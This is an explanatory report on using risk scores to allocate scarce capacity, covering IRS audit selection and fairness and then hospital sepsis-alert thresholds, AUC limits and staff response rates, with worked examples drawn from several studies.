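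Audit revenue fell by 35%, from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion, while staff numbers fell by just over a quarter. An agency that dropped its least productive audits first would expect revenue to fall by a smaller proportion than staff. The comparison is rough, partly because the staff figure includes people who collect debts. Audits also often take years to bring in revenue, so some of the loss from audits that never began has yet to appear. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* quotes Treasury officials as saying that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal year 2026. Most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances, though, so the increase is weak evidence about audits.

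TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes IRS models that learn from current returns how the lines of a return usually relate, and flag returns that look unusual. One model replaced the manual sorting of individual returns, which let the IRS move 14 people to audit work. Another, which selects individual returns for audit, was still a pilot.

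An unusual return may be correct, so a score for strangeness gives neither the probability of an error nor its amount. The IRS would have to compare the scores with audit results before using them in the rule above. TIGTA recommended using audit results and found that the IRS had no process for showing whether the new models were better than the old ones. The IRS agreed to create such a process if it had the staff. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

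### Revenue per hour as the goal

Ranking by revenue per hour recovers the most money from a given staff, and that money pays for public services. This approach also seems to partly explain the IRS's choices. Black and colleagues found that their cost-based selection resembled the actual audits of 2014, which fell heavily on low- and middle-income taxpayers. They argue that focusing narrowly on revenue undermines fairness between income groups.

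Some of the objections concern how the agency measures revenue and cost. Audits of low-income people are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to do them by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of EITC claimants in which up to 75% failed because they did not reply, the letter never reached them or their answer was insufficient. Some of them were probably entitled to the money. Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to reply is more common among Black taxpayers. An agency that counts disallowed claims as recovered tax will overestimate the value of these audits. It could instead use research audits to estimate how much tax is actually owed. It could also try auditing some business income by mail, which the IRS has said it will study.

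Leaving out the taxpayer's burden also favours short audits, because they burden more people in the same number of hours. About two thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, so families wait for money they may need for rent. Suppose a needless audit does $1,500 of harm to the taxpayer who filed return A and $500 to the better-off taxpayer who filed return B. The gain per hour is then $800 − 0.2 × $1,500 = $500 for A and ($6,000 − 0.7 × $500) / 10 = $565 for B, so the agency should audit B first.

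Even with corrected figures, if long audits score badly, people with complicated affairs have a reason to make their audits longer. Elzayn and colleagues also point out that it may be unfair to avoid auditing the people most likely to contest the result. The IRS's stated aim is to promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance, which requires auditing enough returns of every class. That could mean setting a minimum number of audits for each class and ranking returns within the class by revenue per hour. Guidelines also restrict how the IRS uses records of enforcement results, so managers are not free to treat revenue as a target (TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025)).

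Black and colleagues tested one such rule, which requires that the audit rate never fall as income rises. Applying it to the random forest that ranked by probability reduced revenue by only $50 million, to $3.0 billion. Forcing the same model to satisfy standard fairness measures, such as an equal chance of audit for wrong returns at every income, cut revenue to as little as $0.5 billion. Predicting the amount instead of the probability made audit rates rise with income and recovered $10.2 billion, but needed $420 million more in examiner time. Each extra dollar spent brought in about $17 of extra revenue. A strict ranking by revenue per hour puts these audits behind those that take little examiner time, but an agency that could hire more examiners would have good reason to do both.

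## Sepsis alerts in New York hospitals: when recommendations are not always followed

The IRS decides for itself which returns to audit, whereas a hospital's sepsis alert only makes it more likely that someone checks on the patient. Staff ignore some alerts, just as supervisors at the Allegheny hotline override some scores. Staff also check on patients who have no alert, and both kinds of check use the same limited staff time.

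Chan and colleagues built a model of services like this and tested it on records from eight hospitals run by NewYork-Presbyterian. The hospitals already had sepsis alerts based on simple rules and were considering a version based on a risk score. A physician assistant would watch the flagged patients but could check on only a limited number each shift.

### A hundred people and a limited number of slots

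The model's main example has 100 people, whose chances of needing a service are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An algorithm ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting the service if not flagged and a 60% chance if flagged. If the provider flags the top 40, it can expect 24 requests from them and 6 from the other 60, or 30 in total.

With 40 slots, 10 would stay empty. Chan and colleagues call this underutilisation, meaning that the provider has flagged too few people to fill its capacity. Flagging 60 people would produce 36 + 4 = 40 requests, enough to fill every slot.

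There are 30 requests for the 10 slots. In the model, the provider allocates slots at random among the people who ask, much as a first-come, first-served system does. Each request then has a one in three chance of success, however great the person's need. Cannibalisation is the loss when requests from people with less need crowd out requests from people with more. In this case the provider should flag only 30 people.

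The last three columns of this table, calculated from the example, show how many people who need the service get it.

| Flagged | Requests | Average need among requesters | 10 slots | 20 slots | 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 15 | 65% | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 70% | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 71% | **7.1** | **14.2** | 17.8 |
| 40 | 30 | 70% | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
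| 60 | 40 | 65% | 6.5 | 13.0 | **26.0** |
| 100 | 60 | 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A provider that always flagged 40 people would lose 5 of a possible 26 with 40 slots, but only 0.1 of a possible 7.1 with 10 slots. In this example, leaving slots empty loses far more than flagging too many people.

### The lower of two thresholds

To fill its slots exactly, the provider should flag this share of people:

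share flagged = (slots / people − request rate without a flag) / increase in the rate from a flag.

With 40 slots this is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.5, or 60%. The formula adjusts the capacity threshold, which assumes that every flagged case uses a slot. If 60% of flagged people asked for the service and nobody else did, a provider with 12 slots should flag 20 people.

The other threshold gives the list with the highest average need among requesters. Flagging one more person adds half a request on average, which raises the average need only if that person's need is above it. The best list therefore ends at the person whose need equals the average. In the example this happens at 71%, after 29 people, which Chan and colleagues round to 30.

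They prove that the best threshold is the lower of the two, which gives the longer list. With up to about 24 slots, a list of 29 produces enough requests to fill them, and a longer list would only lower the average need. With more slots, the provider should lengthen the list until requests fill them.

Matching flags to capacity can therefore be wrong when slots are scarce. With 10 slots, the formula gives zero flags because the 10 unprompted requests already fill them. Those requests come from people of average need, so only 5 of the 10 need the service. If the provider flags 29 people, it has to turn away about 15 requests, but 7.1 of the 10 people it serves need the service, because it draws at random from a group with greater need. With 20 slots, matching is almost as good as the best rule, serving 14.0 people who need the service against 14.2.

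The rule for investigators with limited time was to use the higher of two thresholds. Chan and colleagues' rule differs because those investigators worked down a ranked list, never looked at cases outside it, and counted the harm of a needless investigation. Chan and colleagues count only the people in need who get served, so an unnecessary check matters only because it uses a slot. With 60 slots or more, their rule flags all 100 people. A provider whose needless checks do harm would also have to apply a cost threshold.

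### The simulation

Chan and colleagues simulated eight-hour shifts using 85,160 hospital encounters. For each shift they drew 200 patients, about the number that one physician assistant covers, and they varied the number of checks the assistant could make from 10 to 100. An alert raised a patient's chance of coming up for a check from 10% to 60%. A check counted as a success if the patient would develop sepsis during the shift. They averaged the results over 8,000 repetitions.

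They compared their rule with two fixed thresholds, one flagging the top 20% of patients (66% recall) and the other the top 40% (78% recall). These thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. To make up a 40% loss, a hospital would need about 67% more checks (1 / 0.6 = 1.67).

A calculation from the model's own figures shows how the longer list can do worse. Suppose the assistant has time for 20 checks.

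- With the top 20% flagged, 43% of the patients who will develop sepsis come up for a check (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.66). So do 20% of all patients, or 40 people. The assistant can see half of them, and so reaches about 21% of the sepsis cases.
- With the top 40% flagged, 49% of the sepsis cases come up, but so do 60 patients in all. The assistant can see a third of them, and reaches about 16% of the cases.

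The longer list has higher recall, but fewer patients with sepsis get checked in time than with the shorter list. When checks were scarce, the best lists were much shorter than either of these. Chan and colleagues tested two models, and the best list covered 8% of patients for one and 4.6% for the other.

A clinician at the hospital system estimated the rates of 10% and 60%, which have not been measured, and no hospital has yet used the rule on its wards. The 40% loss is therefore a reason for a hospital to do the calculation with its own figures, and its own loss could be much smaller.

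### AUC and the choice of a model

Hospitals usually compare prediction models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking.

In the New York data, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.826. Chan and colleagues trained another model on the hospitals' records, for comparison only, and it had a lower AUC of 0.806. But with 10 to 30 checks per shift and each model at its own best threshold, their model found 13.1% more sepsis cases than the Epic model on average, and up to 22.8% more.

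AUC gives every threshold the same weight, but a hospital that can check few patients uses only a narrow range of thresholds. Epic's model had the higher AUC, while the comparison model had higher recall on the short lists that the assistant could handle. Chan and colleagues propose operational AUC, which averages performance over the levels of capacity that a hospital expects, using the best threshold at each level. On this measure, the comparison model scored 0.39 and Epic's 0.34 when capacity ranged from 5% to 15% of patients. The measure requires estimates of response rates and capacity. A hospital whose capacity hardly varies can compare the models at that level instead.

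AUC also leaves out the base rate. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reports and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition common in research. Yet precision was lower under the federal definition, at 6.8% compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3, because the base rates were 1.2% and 2.9%. The thresholds were chosen in the same way. The same pattern appears among the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' validation. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, 0.92, but its precision was 20%, compared with 26% at Oregon, where the AUC was 0.85.

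The figure also depends on which patients are compared. About 68% of the Massachusetts encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so ranking them low was easy. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are closer to those a physician assistant on a ward would watch, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

The AUC also depends on which of a patient's many scores researchers use. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each hospitalisation as one case and 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately. The per-hospitalisation method takes a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, but staff do not know in advance when those eight hours will be. When Tuttle and colleagues muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alert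 could silence a later alert just as the patient was becoming ill.

A model can also score well because its data reflect what doctors already suspect. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that an Epic sepsis model was no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. The second version's AUC fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues moved the time cut-off for scores to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. But in Massachusetts it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

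### If slots are not allocated at random

Random allocation is the most important assumption because it causes the crowding out. It fits an online booking system better than a hospital ward, where the assistant may be able to see the scores and start with the highest. Chan and colleagues therefore reran the simulation, first with half of the checks and then with all of them going to the highest-scoring patients who came up.

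If staff always check the patients with the highest scores first, flagging more patients takes no checks away from those with higher scores. The best policy in the invented population was then to flag everyone. On the hospital data, the rule derived for random allocation stayed close to the best threshold in both reruns, except when checks were very scarce and flagging more patients worked better. The fixed thresholds lost up to 50%. A hospital that does not know how closely staff follow the ranking therefore risks less with the rule than with a fixed threshold.

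The simulation also gives every patient without an alert the same 10% chance of a check. On a real ward, a nurse who asks the assistant to look at someone usually has a reason, so the equal rates probably exaggerate the crowding out. Chan and colleagues show that if unprompted requests tend to come from people at higher risk, the crowding out is weaker and the best list is shorter, while requests from people at lower risk make the best list longer. However, the crowding out would be worse if the assistant always gave priority to patients already in treatment, because fewer checks would be left for new alerts.

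They also assumed that high-risk people respond more strongly to a flag than others do. Every threshold did better under this assumption, but those that ignored capacity still fell well short of the best one.

### Alert volumes and precision in real hospitals

Dutta and colleagues examined a threshold score of 9 out of 100, which balances recall against false positives. Recall was 82.4% and precision 11.4%, so staff would have to evaluate 8.7 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The identity between precision and recall implies that the tool would have flagged about 21% of encounters, or roughly 250 a day across the nine hospitals. Staff never saw these alerts, because the hospitals were testing the model before deciding whether to use it.

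The four systems in Wong and colleagues' study did use theirs. At a recall of 60%, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The figure fell to 4 to 8 when any sepsis later in the same stay was counted. The longer horizon suits a watch list like the one planned in New York, while the shorter one is a better guide for an alert that calls a doctor to the bedside. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number, but precision remained low. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

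The original version did much worse in some places. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, found a precision of 7.6% and a recall of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after onset half the time. Moving the threshold cannot fix that, because an alert after onset gives no warning, whatever score triggers it.

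Some hospitals have considered staff attention when setting the threshold. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier rule-based alert produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. For the new model, the team aimed for 80% recall but accepted 76%, choosing a cut-off of 0.05 to avoid alert fatigue.

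### How often staff respond

The New York simulation assumes a response rate of 60%, which is higher than the rates at two health systems that use alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department system in which nurses passed about 55% of the alerts they received on to physicians. Patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023, which Mirugwe attributes as much to fatigue and workload as to the model. Acknowledging an alert only means clicking on a screen, so neither figure measures how many patients were checked because of an alert.

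To know that, a hospital has to compare patients with and without alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* summarises a randomised trial in Thailand that did so for treatment. Among sepsis patients in the alert group, 68% received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. This increase of about 8 points can't be compared directly with the 50 points in the simulation, which concern checks rather than treatment, but it suggests that alerts may change behaviour less than the simulation assumes.

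If a flag raised the request rate in the 100-person example by 8 points, from 10% to 18%, the best list for 10 slots would grow from 29 people to 43. The 10 slots would then reach 5.7 people in need, compared with 7.1 when the flag adds 50 points and 5.0 with no flags. With 40 slots, flagging everyone would produce only 18 requests. When alerts have little effect, a hospital has more to gain from making staff more likely to act on them than from finding the best threshold.

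In the model, the response rate also stays at 60% however many people the provider flags. The emergency department's staff gave up on its first alert, which suggests that the rate can fall as false alerts accumulate. If lengthening the list from 40 people to 60 cut the response rate from 60% to 40%, the longer list would produce 24 + 4 = 28 requests, fewer than the 30 from the shorter list, and more slots would stay empty. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found that many trainee doctors consider existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Before lengthening a list, a hospital should measure how staff respond at two or three thresholds.

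Alerts can nevertheless save lives. The best evidence comes from a trial that introduced a simple rule-based alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in random order. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports that 14.6% of patients in the screening group triggered the alert. Fewer patients in that group died in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Because the alert was not a predictive model, the trial supports screening in general but not any particular score or threshold.

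The evidence for predictive models is weaker. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a five-hospital study of another system, TREWS, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff chose which alerts to confirm, so the patients may have differed in other ways. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares one health system before and after clinicians could see Epic's score. Mortality among all inpatients was 1.21%, against 1.82% expected from the earlier data, and antibiotic use also fell. A drop of a third is large for an alert about one condition, and other changes over the same four months could explain part of it.

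### Thresholds that move with the workload

Chan and colleagues' rule gives one threshold for a given level of capacity, but a ward's workload changes from hour to hour. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues, who studied 24 hospitals during the pandemic, note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short. Raising the threshold as the workload rises would be less drastic than pausing the alerts.

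Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, work out how such a threshold should move. Patients arrive one at a time, and each decision affects how much capacity is left for later arrivals. They prove that the best rule is to treat a person when

benefit to this person > expected loss to later arrivals from using the capacity now.

They call the right-hand side the dynamic shadow cost. It is the shadow price of capacity, recalculated for each state of the queue.

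In an invented example, an assistant has one check left, and one more patient will come up before the shift ends, equally likely to have a 30% or a 4% risk of sepsis. That patient's average risk is 17%, so the current patient should get the check only if their risk is above 17%. If two more patients are still to come, the assistant can use the check on the first if that patient has a 30% risk and otherwise save it for the second. Saving the check is then worth (30% + 17%) / 2 = 23.5%, and the threshold rises to that level. If the assistant has two checks left and only one more patient to come, there are enough for both patients, so the shadow cost is zero and the current patient should get a check at any risk.

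In practice, future arrivals are unknown, so Hu and colleagues estimate the shadow costs from past records. They estimate how much each kind of person gains from treatment at each queue length, then how each decision changes the queue. They use both estimates to calculate the value of having a short queue instead of a long one.

They tested this on simulated patients in an emergency department with a fast-track queue that holds only three people. Almost everyone gains from the fast track, so a rule that sends everyone who would gain keeps it full. The best rule keeps places free for the quarter of patients whom delay harms most. A rule learned from 2,000 to 10,000 past arrivals did far better than the first rule, and came closer to the best one as the number of past arrivals increased.

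In another simulation, a company chose which customers could wait for a human agent and which went to an automated service. The best rule was especially selective when the queue was short, because keeping it short helps the next customer, who may need a human urgently.

This need not contradict the advice in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) to raise the risk score needed for human review as the backlog grows. Hu and colleagues apply their cut-off to the benefit of seeing a human agent, which shrinks as the wait gets longer. Fewer people therefore pass the cut-off when the queue is long, even if the cut-off is lower. A hospital that sets its threshold on a risk score, which does not change with the queue, would have to raise the threshold to get the same effect.

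Both of Hu and colleagues' simulations use invented arrivals, and neither measures one drawback of a moving threshold. The same score could trigger an alert on a quiet night but not on a busy one, and nurses might take the missing alert as a sign that the patient was safe.
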